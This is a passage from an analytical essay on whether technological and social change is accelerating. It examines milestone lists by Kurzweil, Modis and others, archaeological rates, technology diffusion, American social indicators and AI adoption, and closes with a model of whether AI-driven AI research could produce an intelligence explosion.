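The historical record gives mixed results when the test is scaled up to longer periods. In Christiano's own list of doubling times since the year 0, no doubling took less than a third as long as the one before, which fits a slow takeoff. But in the population estimates that Kremer used, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 7 million in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC, so as farming spread, population doubled in a thousand years without first doubling over any four-thousand-year period. These are among the figures that Garfinkel traced to a speculative paragraph, however, so they are weak evidence.

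Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because he thinks someone will build AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds AI that is excellent at it, and that the weaker AI will already raise growth. This reasoning doesn't come from the historical data. A critic can object that world output may respond too late to be a useful warning. A company might use its best systems only for its own research, or laws and slow customers might delay wider use, while the systems improve rapidly. Christiano can answer that companies would have enormous incentives to sell what they have, but his test would still miss a rapid rise in capability before widespread deployment.

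### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the non-profit Forethought, avoid some of these difficulties in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by forecasting technological progress instead of output. They argue that AI could drive a century's worth of progress in less than a decade, and ask readers to imagine the developments of the last hundred years compressed into ten. At that speed, the thirteen days that leaders had to make decisions during the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours.

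They base the estimate on research effort, and argue that AI's contribution is growing hundreds of times faster than the human one. We can use Bloom and his co-authors' equation to estimate how much effort would be enough. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and *β* is 3, their estimate for the American economy. Over a century, the level of technology then rises 2.7-fold, and research effort must grow about 20-fold to keep the pace steady as ideas become harder to find. Making the same progress in a decade requires ten times as much effort at every stage, so effort would have to jump tenfold at the start and end at about 200 times its original level.

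A 200-fold increase sounds impossible for human researchers, but much less so for software that companies can copy. But Bloom and his co-authors count laboratories and equipment as part of research effort, so their evidence covers cases where these grow along with the number of scientists. With 200 times as much thinking and the same number of laboratories, progress could be far slower than the equation implies.

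More thinking can partly make up for this, because researchers can choose better experiments, learn more from each one and replace some with simulations. AI could also help build more laboratories, though construction takes time. The century of progress would therefore probably arrive unevenly. It could come quickly in mathematics and software, which need few physical experiments, and much later in medicine, where learning what a drug does to people over ten years may take ten years, however many researchers work on it.

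## Whether the historical record exaggerates acceleration

Many arguments for a rapid takeoff assume that change really has sped up. But people know much more about recent events than about ancient ones, divide the recent past more finely, and may overrate its importance. Any of these can make change seem to accelerate when its pace is steady. This is the recency effect. Ogburn warned that it would exaggerate the growth of any list of inventions he compiled, because recent records are fuller.

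Lists of milestones are the most exposed to it, because whoever compiles them decides which events are major.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, whose graph of Moore's law Yudkowsky had questioned, proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that living things and technologies both evolve by using the results of one stage to produce the next, so each stage takes less time. Success also attracts money and people, which raises the growth rate further. Any single method eventually runs out of room for improvement, but a new one replaces it. This theory resembles Ogburn's account of invention combined with Hart's succession of S-curves, but Kurzweil extends it back to the first cells.

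Ray Kurzweil claims that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes in approach, doubles about every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. That figure fits a pace that doubles all at once at the start of each decade. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is still nearly 15,000 years.

Kurzweil restated his law of accelerating returns in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that human intelligence will increase a billionfold by 2045, when people merge with the intelligence they have created.

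Kurzweil's best-known historical evidence is a graph in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the wait until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The first wait, from the origin of life to cells, is two billion years, and the last, from the personal computer to the World Wide Web, is 14 years.

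Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the personal computer was about 30 years old when the book appeared. In both cases, the wait for the next event was about half the time between the event and the present. If that pattern held exactly, the waits would shrink to nothing at the present, and the rate of change would have become infinite in 2005. Kurzweil says instead that growth rates will stay finite, and he gets the date of 2045 from his forecasts of computing power. But the line would end at the present whenever someone drew it, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

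The claim about paradigm shifts also implies a forecast. If the wait between shifts was 14 years in the mid-1970s and has halved every decade, it should now be about five months. It is hard to name two changes a year as large as the World Wide Web, even with recent progress in AI, though Kurzweil could dispute this because he has no fixed rule for what counts as a shift.

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins ran into the same difficulty with a more precise forecast. In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983) he identified a series of "mindsteps", irreversible changes in how people see the world, which he associated with inventions such as writing, printing and the telescope. His formula put the next ones in 2021, 2045 and 2051, with a limit in 2053. The waits of 24 and 6 years shrink by a factor of four, and

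24 + 6 + 1.5 + … = 32,

which is why the series ends 32 years after 2021. That year has passed without any event that people generally recognise as a mindstep. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a sympathetic reader might accept it as close enough. But if a change in world view can be a year late and still count, and nobody has said in advance what such a change would look like, the forecast is almost impossible to refute.

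### A straight line from a steady world

Suppose notable events happen at a constant rate of one a year, but a historian remembers fewer of the older ones. She lists one each from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes even though the rate of events is constant.

Now move the historian back to the year 1000 and let her use the same habit.

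| Years before the observer | Wait until the next milestone | Date, for an observer in 2026 | Date, for an observer in 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 years | 98,000 BC | 99,000 BC |
| 10,000 | 9,000 years | 8000 BC | 9000 BC |
| 1,000 | 900 years | 1026 | AD 1 |
| 100 | None yet | 1926 | 900 |

She draws the same line and concludes that history is about to reach its climax in the year 1000. Her modern counterpart lists nothing between 8000 BC and 1026, leaving out both events that made her own time look so eventful.

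The general rule is that the density of listed events is proportional to 1/age. The number of events listed between ages *a* and *b* is then *c* ln(*b*/*a*), where *c* is a constant, so each event is some fixed factor *r* closer to the present than the one before. An event at age *A* is followed by one at *A*/*r*, and the wait between them is

*A*(1 − 1/*r*).

The wait is a fixed fraction of the age, so the plot is a straight line on logarithmic axes for any *r*. In the example, *r* is 10 and the fraction is nine-tenths. Kurzweil's first and last waits are about half the age, which corresponds to an *r* of 2.

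The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that people may remember the past in roughly this way. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he reported his own pattern, in which the main events of the last 40,000 years fall at intervals that keep halving and converge around 2040. He then questioned it, explaining that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the convergence, so he may have picked the events that fit.

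He also allows each date a generous error of about 10%. If this means 10% of the time between the event and 2040, the entry for classical Greece, 2,560 years before 2040, could fall anywhere in a period of about 500 years. It would be surprising to find a period that long in which nothing important happened.

Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notes that Europeans began printing around 1444, reached America 48 years later, and began the Reformation 24 years after that. If the waits keep halving, they add up to 96 years, and history converges in 1540. He proposes that people and history books give equal space to periods that double in length as they go further back, which is again the 1/age rule. The last 80 years get as much space as the 160 before them, or the 320 before those.

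Kurzweil's graph contains some fairly clear examples of uneven division. He treats art and early cities as one event, although the oldest cave paintings predate the first cities by tens of thousands of years. He also combines printing with the experimental method, which came more than a century later. But he lists the computer and the personal computer separately, although they are only about 30 years apart. Someone in the year 5000 might well combine these two with the World Wide Web and AI into a single event.

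The construction doesn't prove that the pace of change has been steady, and the computer may deserve two entries. But the straight line isn't evidence either way, because we would expect to see it whether or not change was accelerating.

### Fifteen lists with a common weakness

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had chosen his events to suit his theory. He replied that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", and plotted 15 lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The events on these lists scatter around much the same line.

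This is a good answer to the charge that one man's tastes produced the pattern, but not to the recency effect, which all the compilers probably share. Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries. To test for the effect, we would need lists from people who lived at different times. Morgan in 1877 and Lowie in 1917 both drew up timetables in which the pace seemed to reach its height in their own day. The recency effect would produce this pattern, but steady exponential growth would also have given each of them a crowded recent past.

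The lists are also less independent than they look. Modis collected all 15, and two are his own. He supplied the dates for several others, including those of Sagan, the museum and the biochemist Paul Boyer. Of the first 12 lists he gathered, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis added one of his own partly to fill that gap. The many authorities therefore agree mainly about the distant past, while the forecast depends on the last few points.

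Sagan's list shows how a list's format can create the appearance of acceleration. He compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475. Between 620 million and 41 million years ago, his events come once every 41 million years on average, or one per day. In the last 4,800 years, they come once every 480 years, or about one per second. There is no acceleration within either period. The average gap between events is roughly 86,400 times shorter in the second period because a day has 86,400 seconds. Modis noticed the problem and wrote that Sagan seemed to be listing what happened in each unit of the calendar.

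### Modis's slowdown

Modis used much the same lists to argue that acceleration was ending. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 302 dates from 13 lists into 28 "canonical" milestones running from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity that each adds is

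Δ*C* = *I*/Δ*T*,

where *I* is the common importance and Δ*T* is the wait. A milestone that lasts 50 years before the next one therefore adds four times as much complexity as one that lasts 200.

Modis calculates complexity from the reciprocal of the time between milestones rather than measuring it directly, so any bias in the dates carries over into the result. The way he grouped the dates may add to that bias. He sorted them into periods that get longer the further back they go and counted one cluster of events in each, so ancient events millions of years apart can merge into one milestone while modern events 50 years apart stay separate. He says the periods weren't arbitrary because he chose them to match clusters he could already see, but the lists those clusters come from may also group ancient events more coarsely than recent ones.

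Modis fitted two curves to the result. In the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the last, which is also what a list would show if each event were 2.1 times closer to the present than the one before. The other curve is the bell-shaped yearly growth of a logistic quantity, and it peaks in about 1990. Modis preferred the logistic, reporting a confidence level of 70% for it and 30% for the exponential. These figures describe how well each curve fits, not how likely it is to be true.

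Much depends on the most recent gaps between milestones. Modis put modern physics about 100 years before he wrote, DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy 50 years before, and the Internet and the human genome 5 years before. The last two gaps are therefore 50 and 45 years, which makes the curve bend away from an exponential. On an exponential curve, the last gap would have been about 23 years, putting a milestone in the early 1970s, when the first microprocessors went on sale. Kurzweil, who counts the personal computer as a separate event, sees no bend. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* similarly argues that Modis's data can be read either as the first half of a logistic curve or as a run-up to a singularity.

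The logistic curve put the next three milestones in about 2038, 2083 and 2152. The exponential curve put them in 2013, 2020 and 2023, with later ones coming faster and faster until, by about 2026, all the change that could ever happen would have happened.

The exponential has clearly failed. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, written about twenty years later, Modis says that it predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none appeared. (These dates are five years earlier than his original ones, which fits counting from the Internet milestone in 1995 instead of from 2000.) Someone else might count the smartphone or deep learning as milestones, but no selection would be enough, because the curve required infinitely many by now.

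The logistic has also predicted poorly. In his update, Modis expected the next milestone around 2033 and thought it might be a cluster of advances that included AI. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) already treats AI as the latest milestone, and *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026) dates it to 2023. That is 10 to 15 years earlier than predicted. It also means that the wait between milestones fell from 46 years to 28 after the date when waits were supposed to start getting longer.

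Modis has fitted a new curve to 14 milestones in human history, starting with fire. The curve peaks between the Internet and AI, in roughly 2015 if we interpolate between their dates, and he expects the next milestone around 2050. He still forecasts a slowdown, but the peak is about 25 years later than before. He calls the method approximate and a heuristic indicator, which seems fair. The timing of the peak depends on one or two recent milestones, so the analysis is weak evidence about whether we have passed it.

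### Measured change in tools and buildings

One way to avoid judging importance is to measure objects. To find out whether culture changes faster than animals' bodies do, the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals (*The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, 2012). The artefact measurements included the length of spear points, the thickness of pots and the size of longhouses. Most of the artefacts are North American.

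He expressed the rates in darwins, a unit from biology. If the average size of something goes from *x*₁ to *x*₂ over a time Δ*t*, measured in millions of years, the rate is

|ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*.

If spear points grow from 50 to 55 millimetres in a century, the rate is about 950 darwins. The unit measures proportional change, so researchers can use it to compare how fast pots, houses and finches' beaks change.

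For both artefacts and animals, the measured rate of change falls steeply as the interval gets longer. For artefacts, an interval ten times as long gives a rate only about a quarter as high. This makes it misleading to compare the average rates, which are about 4,700 darwins for artefacts and 3,200 for animals, so Perreault compared the two groups over equal intervals. Artefacts still change faster, and their lead grows with the interval. They typically change by 2.2% over one year and 42% over a thousand years, compared with about 1.5% and 6% for animals.

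The measured rate falls over longer intervals because they hide reversals. Suppose the walls of a region's pots thicken from 6 to 8 millimetres over 50 years, then return to 6 over the next 50. An archaeologist with pots from all three dates finds two rapid changes of about 5,800 darwins each, while one with only the first and last pots finds no change.

Changes must often reverse, because spear points 5 centimetres long that grew by 2.2% every year, Perreault's yearly figure, would be more than 100,000 kilometres long after a thousand years. If each year's change were equally likely to go either way, the typical net change would grow with the square root of time, and a tenfold longer interval would cut the measured rate to about a third. The observed fall to a quarter is slightly steeper. Tools probably also stop changing once they reach a size that works, since a spear point breaks if it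 is too long. Measurement error may contribute too, because a small error looks like a very fast change when the interval is short.

This matters for acceleration because older finds are usually further apart in time. More of the older record has disappeared, so archaeologists must compare objects separated by centuries instead of decades, and the long gaps partly explain the slow rates they find. In Perreault's data, an artefact ten times as old has a measured rate about 44% lower. His regression on age doesn't adjust for interval length, but the interval affects the rate so strongly that it would explain the whole difference if intervals were only about 2.6 times as long for each tenfold increase in age. Perreault concludes more cautiously that the effect explains the apparent acceleration at least in part.

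His results apply less directly to the growth of technology. Pots can get thicker and thinner for centuries without any invention, but a society's stock of inventions mostly grows, so measuring over long intervals should hide less of the change. Population and output are an intermediate case. They generally rise over the long run, but wars, plagues and famines interrupt that growth, and estimates spaced a thousand years apart miss the booms and collapses in between. A low average rate for the early farming era could therefore include centuries of rapid growth and decline.

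### Series with a fixed unit

The best protection against these problems is a data series that counts the same thing throughout, covers it completely, and uses periods of equal length. Few series meet all three conditions, but some come close.

Kurzweil's data on computing speed are better evidence of acceleration than his milestones. He plotted the speed that $1,000 could buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. A calculation per second is the same in any decade, so the recency effect can't explain the shorter doubling times. The percentage growth rate really rose, although Kurzweil chose famous machines rather than all those on sale.

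The rate of improvement in computing doesn't seem to have kept rising. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2022 that the computing speed per dollar of graphics chips had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006. They used a different measure of speed, so their figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier estimates, but the gap is large. Computing is also one of the fastest-moving technologies ever, so even a perfect series for it would be weak evidence about other technologies.

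Chemical elements are an even cleaner unit, because nobody can inflate the recent count by splitting one element into two. In 1946 the inventor Buckminster Fuller published a chart of their discovery as evidence that knowledge was accelerating. Chemists found about 20 elements in the eighteenth century and 50 in the nineteenth, and scientists have added about 35 since 1900. Discovery sped up and then slowed, but the slowdown mainly reflects how few elements were left to find, so we can infer almost nothing from it about science as a whole.

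World population is a broader test. It grew about 20-fold between 1000 and 2000, from roughly 300 million to 6.1 billion. If it had grown as fast in the previous thousand years, only about 15 million people would have been alive in AD 1. But a Chinese census counted nearly 58 million people in AD 2. Ancient population figures are poor, as the dispute over Hanson's eras showed, but no plausible error is large enough to close this gap. The comparison also uses equal intervals, so Perreault's effect can't produce the gap, and it doesn't depend on deciding which events were important.

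Population grew at a much higher percentage rate in the second millennium than in the first. This is far stronger evidence of acceleration than any list of milestones, though it doesn't show whether the rate rose smoothly or jumped. The acceleration ended in 1968, when the percentage growth rate peaked. The number of people added each year peaked in 1997, according to a logistic curve that Modis fitted to the figures since 1950.

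## Whether society changes as fast as its technology

The world's population grew faster after the year 1000 than before it, but that doesn't show that people's customs changed faster. Boas, Goldenweiser and Lowie wrote about whole cultures, including religion, law, family life and art. Most of the later evidence concerns population, machines and output, because these are easier to count. Technology could grow smoothly while institutions stand still for decades and then change suddenly, in which case the anthropologists and the people who fit growth curves could both be right. This matters for forecasts because slow institutions could delay the effects of fast invention.

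### Ogburn's cultural lag

Ogburn thought that tools and machines usually change first and institutions and customs adjust later. He called the delay "cultural lag". Some customs depend on technology more than others. Rules for handling machinery have to change when the machinery does, but religion and the family are only partly tied to technology.

One of his main cases is the law on industrial accidents. An injured American worker in the nineteenth century had to sue and prove the employer was at fault. The employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker or a colleague had been careless or that the worker had known the risk. This made some sense in a small workshop with hand tools, but heavy machinery injures people even when nobody has been careless. Such machinery was common by about 1870, but American states only began passing lasting laws to compensate workers regardless of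 fault in 1911, about forty years later.

The end of this lag is hard to date. Mississippi was the last state to pass such a law, in 1948, which makes the lag nearly eighty years instead of forty, and many of the laws left out farm workers. The start is just as uncertain, since textile mills had been injuring people long before 1870. Germany introduced accident insurance in 1884, so courts and employers may have delayed the American laws more than any natural slowness of culture did.

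The sociologist C. Wright Mills made the deeper objection in 1959 that calling something a lag requires first deciding what change ought to have happened, so a political judgement can be mistaken for a measurement of time. The objection is weaker against Ogburn's accident case, because few people would defend leaving injured workers with nothing. It is much harder to say when family life or religion has properly adjusted to the car. To show that lags are getting longer as technology speeds up, Ogburn would also have needed many cases with start and end dates chosen by the same rule.

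The American writer Alvin Toffler gave the popular version of the idea in *Future Shock* (1970), arguing that too much change in too short a time leaves people disoriented. Much as Lowie had done with his hundred-year-old pupil, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about 62 years, of which people spent the first 650 in caves. He also made a testable claim, that people's ties to places, jobs and one another were becoming more temporary. Americans had indeed been moving between regions more often for much of the century, but from about 1980 they moved less and less.

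### Three things that can speed up

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks writers on acceleration often study one kind of change and assume the others accompany it. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter of his book on the subject, he distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of acceleration | What speeds up | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Transport, communication, production and other processes with a goal | Higher average speeds, or more goods and messages handled per hour |
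| Social change | Turnover in jobs, families, beliefs and habits | Shorter periods in which past experience is a reliable guide |
| Pace of life | The number of things people do or experience in a day | Time-use records showing shorter meals, less sleep or more multitasking, and surveys in which more people feel rushed |

The evidence for the first kind is by far the best. For the second, Rosa's test is what the philosopher Hermann Lübbe called the "contraction of the present", a shortening of the period in which people can still rely on what they have learned. This test is demanding, because a single large change doesn't pass it. Taylorism, a system of closely timed and standardised tasks, changed working life in factories a great deal, but change in working life accelerated only if later reorganisations came at shorter and shorter intervals.

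The third kind is puzzling, because faster machines should leave people with more free time. Rosa argues that people respond by doing more. If someone travels twice as fast but three times as far, travel takes 50% longer. He cites a 1975 American survey in which owners of washing machines spent four minutes a day more at home than people without them. This is weak evidence that the machines caused the difference, since larger families have more laundry and more reason to buy a washing machine. Historical estimates of housework support him better. Between 1900 and 2005, working-age women's housework fell by about 18 hours a week while men's rose by 13, so a couple saved only about five hours a week despite the new appliances.

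Rosa is less convincing about the feeling of being rushed. People have complained of it in waves since at least the eighteenth century, and he takes this as a strong sign that the pace of life has kept rising. But the complaints could equally mean that people in every generation find their own time hectic.

### How quickly inventions spread

Rosa quotes a popular comparison from the anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen, in which radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the internet four. The dates are doubtful. This account has television appearing a quarter of a century after the invention of radio in the 1890s, so the 13 years would end in the 1930s, when hardly anyone owned a set. The internet's four years leave out the two decades when mainly researchers used it. Rosa also repeats a figure of 174 years for the typewriter, counted from a 1714 patent that seems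 never to have led to a machine on sale. Counting from the first commercially successful typewriter, in 1874, gives 14 years. Rosa doesn't think such figures settle whether social change has accelerated.

The economists Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used a more careful method on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. A country may have few telephones because it got them late, or because it got them early and never bought many. They tell these apart by the shape of the curve. In their formula, the logarithm of a technology's use includes a term proportional to

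ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*),

where *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, the delay before the technology arrives. This term adds to the growth rate in proportion to 1/(*t* − *τ* − *D*), so it adds ten times as much five years after arrival as it does after fifty. If use is low but climbing steeply, the technology arrived recently. If use is low and the curve has already flattened, it arrived long ago and people never took it up widely.

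The average adoption lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) wrote that the lags had been shrinking throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend began long before computers. They also found that differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explained 18%.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a larger study published as a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, suggests that the trend has continued. It extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable ones, and found that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of that fall may be artificial, because data from the 2020s can't yet show a 50-year lag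 for a technology invented in 2000. The slowest countries haven't adopted it yet. This problem matters much less for the nineteenth century, when the lags Comin and Hobijn measured were already shrinking.

A country can get new technologies sooner than ever, however, without using them enough to change much. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), followed 25 technologies and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got a technology, but falling further behind in how much they used it. Fink and his co-authors estimate that developing countries use technologies about half as intensively as advanced countries do, although the gap seems to be narrowing for technologies invented since 2000.

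### A century of American social indicators

Social change is harder to measure directly, since nobody has a good list of social inventions. Ogburn and his colleague S. C. Gilfillan drew one up in 1933, and its 50 entries included basketball, Esperanto and the League of Nations. *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?* (Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley, 2021) therefore used statistics on how people live. It is the source of the claim that American society changed faster in the first half of the twentieth century than in recent decades.

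They collected American data, from about 1900 to 2020 where possible, and sorted them into seven categories: population; health; home, education and leisure; religion; work; wealth; and law and order. They chose what to include partly by using a psychological scale that ranks events such as bereavement, divorce and dismissal by how stressful they are. They also drew on sociologists' repeated studies of Muncie, Indiana, which began in the 1920s. They compared earlier and later parts of each series by eye or with simple statistics. They did not combine the series into one index because they saw no sensible way to add measures as different as divorce rates and life expectancy.

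Many of the series changed faster early on. Deaths of mothers in childbirth fell by about 12% a year between 1935 and 1956, from 582 per 100,000 births to 40. They then fell by about 4% a year, to 7.1 in 1998. The mix of occupations has recently changed less than half as fast as it did in the 1900s and 1940s. Beliefs could follow the same pattern. In Muncie, 94% of high-school students agreed in 1924 that Christianity was the one true religion and that everyone should convert to it. In 1977, 41% agreed, and in 1999, 42% did.

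In other series, change was faster after 1950. The United States was about 90% white throughout the first half of the century but a little over 70% white by the end of the period. The share of Americans who accepted sexual relationships between people of the same sex doubled from 22% in about 1993 to 44% in 2012. The share with no religion rose from 2% in 1948 to 21% in 2019. Kavanagh and his co-authors treat several of these changes as the continuation of old trends, but a trend that began after 1950 isn't evidence that society changed faster before 1950.

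Some of their comparisons also measure turbulence more than lasting change. They report that the standard deviation of yearly population change was over three times as large in 1901–1950 as in the following half-century, and that the suicide rate also varied much more in the earlier period. Wars, influenza and the Depression explain much of this. A country can go through a depression without much change to its families, churches and laws.

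The study is good evidence against the idea that every part of American life has been changing faster and faster. It is weaker evidence of a general slowdown, because a different choice of indicators could change the result. Kavanagh and colleagues also suggest that social change comes in bursts separated by long periods of stability, which fits Goldenweiser's view. But their examples of bursts, such as the break-up of the Soviet Union, come from outside their data.

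### Songs, cars and the game of go

In *The pace of modern culture* (2020), Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and their colleagues measured how fast culture changes. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they analysed 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models from 1950 to 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890 and 170,577 *British Medical Journal* articles from 1960 to 2008. They used a computer to track traits such as loud guitars in songs, wheelbase in cars and subjects in the texts, then compared the traits' rates of change with those of moths, snails and Darwin's finches.

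The cultural traits changed at about the same pace as the animals, which biologists had studied because they evolve unusually fast. That is still slower than most people would expect. Leroi explains that fashions tend to reverse. Guitar rock goes out of favour, sounds fresh again a few years later and returns to the charts, so music can change constantly for fifty years with little net change.

Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) describes two serious limits of the comparison. The team had no data on computers or phones, which Leroi expects would have changed much faster than any animal. Perreault objects that most of the animals breed about once a year, so culture that keeps up with them is changing far faster than a species with human generations could. Leroi replies that a song also takes about a year to inspire new ones. Neither argument concerns acceleration,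 because average rates can't show whether culture was changing faster in 2010 than in 1960.

The game of go provides one of the few tests of whether society changes as fast as its technology. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measures how much the popularity of opening moves has shifted from one year to the next since 1945. Because every interval is one year long, the results avoid the distortion that Perreault found. The shifts grew steadily larger after the arrival of the internet, peaked just after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and then became smaller again. Players adopted the new ideas very quickly, but the way they played did not keep changing faster, even though go programs remained far stronger than any human.

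### AI at home and at work

AI is now spreading much faster among individuals than among firms. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later. By October 2025 it reported 800 million, about a tenth of the world's population, so the number had doubled roughly every eight months. In US Census Bureau surveys, 3.7% of firms were using AI in September 2023 and about 10% in the autumn of 2025, a doubling time of around 17 months.

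In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether it used AI in any business function, which also covers tasks such as marketing and bookkeeping. By the end of the year, about 18% of firms reported using AI. Most of the jump from earlier figures came from the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series would show a sudden acceleration that never happened. The survey also counts a firm with three employees the same as one with thirty thousand.

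Neither series measures how much people use AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user, and a firm can answer yes if a single employee uses AI to draft advertisements. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a firm may have to check its legal duties, connect old software and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Courts and legislatures usually take longer still, as they did with the accident laws Ogburn described.

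Fast invention, fast adoption and fast institutional change don't reliably go together. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan and later the East Asian "tigers", such as South Korea and Taiwan, sharply reduced the delay before they adopted new technologies as they grew rich, largely by using what others had already invented. In the United States, new technologies have kept arriving quickly since 1970, but productivity growth has mostly been slower and many social indicators have changed less. Technology and social change may still be closely linked. American productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970, when Kavanagh and his co-authors think society also changed more than it has since. Perhaps society changes when people reorganise their work and homes around a technology, as they did with electricity and the car, rather than when they first get it. If so, the number of firms that have rebuilt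 their work around AI is a better sign of coming social change than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

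## Whether AI that does AI research would speed growth up again

AI companies do AI research, and they have probably gone further than other firms in rebuilding their work around AI. Using AI to do this research could restore the feedback loop that broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers can handle.

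The loop could work through software or through the wider economy. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, so the same computers can run more or better AI researchers, which find still better algorithms. In the economic loop, AI raises output or a company's revenue, and the money pays for more chips and data centres. The economic loop is slower because people have to build the chips and data centres, whereas a company can use a better algorithm almost at once.

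In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued, as Davidson had in 2021, that standard economic models generally predict explosive growth, about ten times faster than today's, once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. After reviewing objections such as regulation and production bottlenecks, they concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be very confident of it.

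In a later podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they rejected an intelligence explosion but expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. These views are compatible because someone can doubt that software alone could cause an explosion and still expect rapid growth once chips, factories and AI labour all grow together.

### When the software loop runs away

Suppose that software quality *A* equals cumulative research effort *E* raised to a power *r*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research, then the effort added each year is proportional to *A*:

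d*E*/d*t* = *kA* = *kE*^*r*.

This is the equation behind the doomsday formula for population, with *r* in place of 1 + *b*. Each doubling of cumulative effort requires adding twice as much effort as the previous doubling did, but AI adds it 2^*r* times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … adds up to about 7.7, so all the doublings together take about 7.7 times as long as the first. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and progress slows but never stops. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

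| Doubling of cumulative effort | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth | 21 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Tenth | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| First ten together | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

So the percentage growth rate rises only if *r* is above 1.

### Estimates of *r*

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how researchers usually estimate the returns to research (*r*), by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If software quality doubled three times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, *r* would be 1.5.

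The best-known estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so *r* could easily be below 1 in two of the subfields. All three central estimates are far above the value of about a third that figures from Bloom and colleagues imply for the American economy.

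These estimates measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers, which is a poor measure when companies keep much of their research secret. They also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that the total stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. If more computing power produced some of the gains that the estimates credit to researchers, *r* would be lower in a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips. Some algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

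Estimates may also understate progress, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use tools. Ho and Whitfill themselves say the data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise, and call for experiments.

Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would be if the central estimates were right. They use Bloom and his co-authors' equation with an extra exponent, *λ*:

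growth rate of *A* = *cS*^*λ*·*A*^(−*β*).

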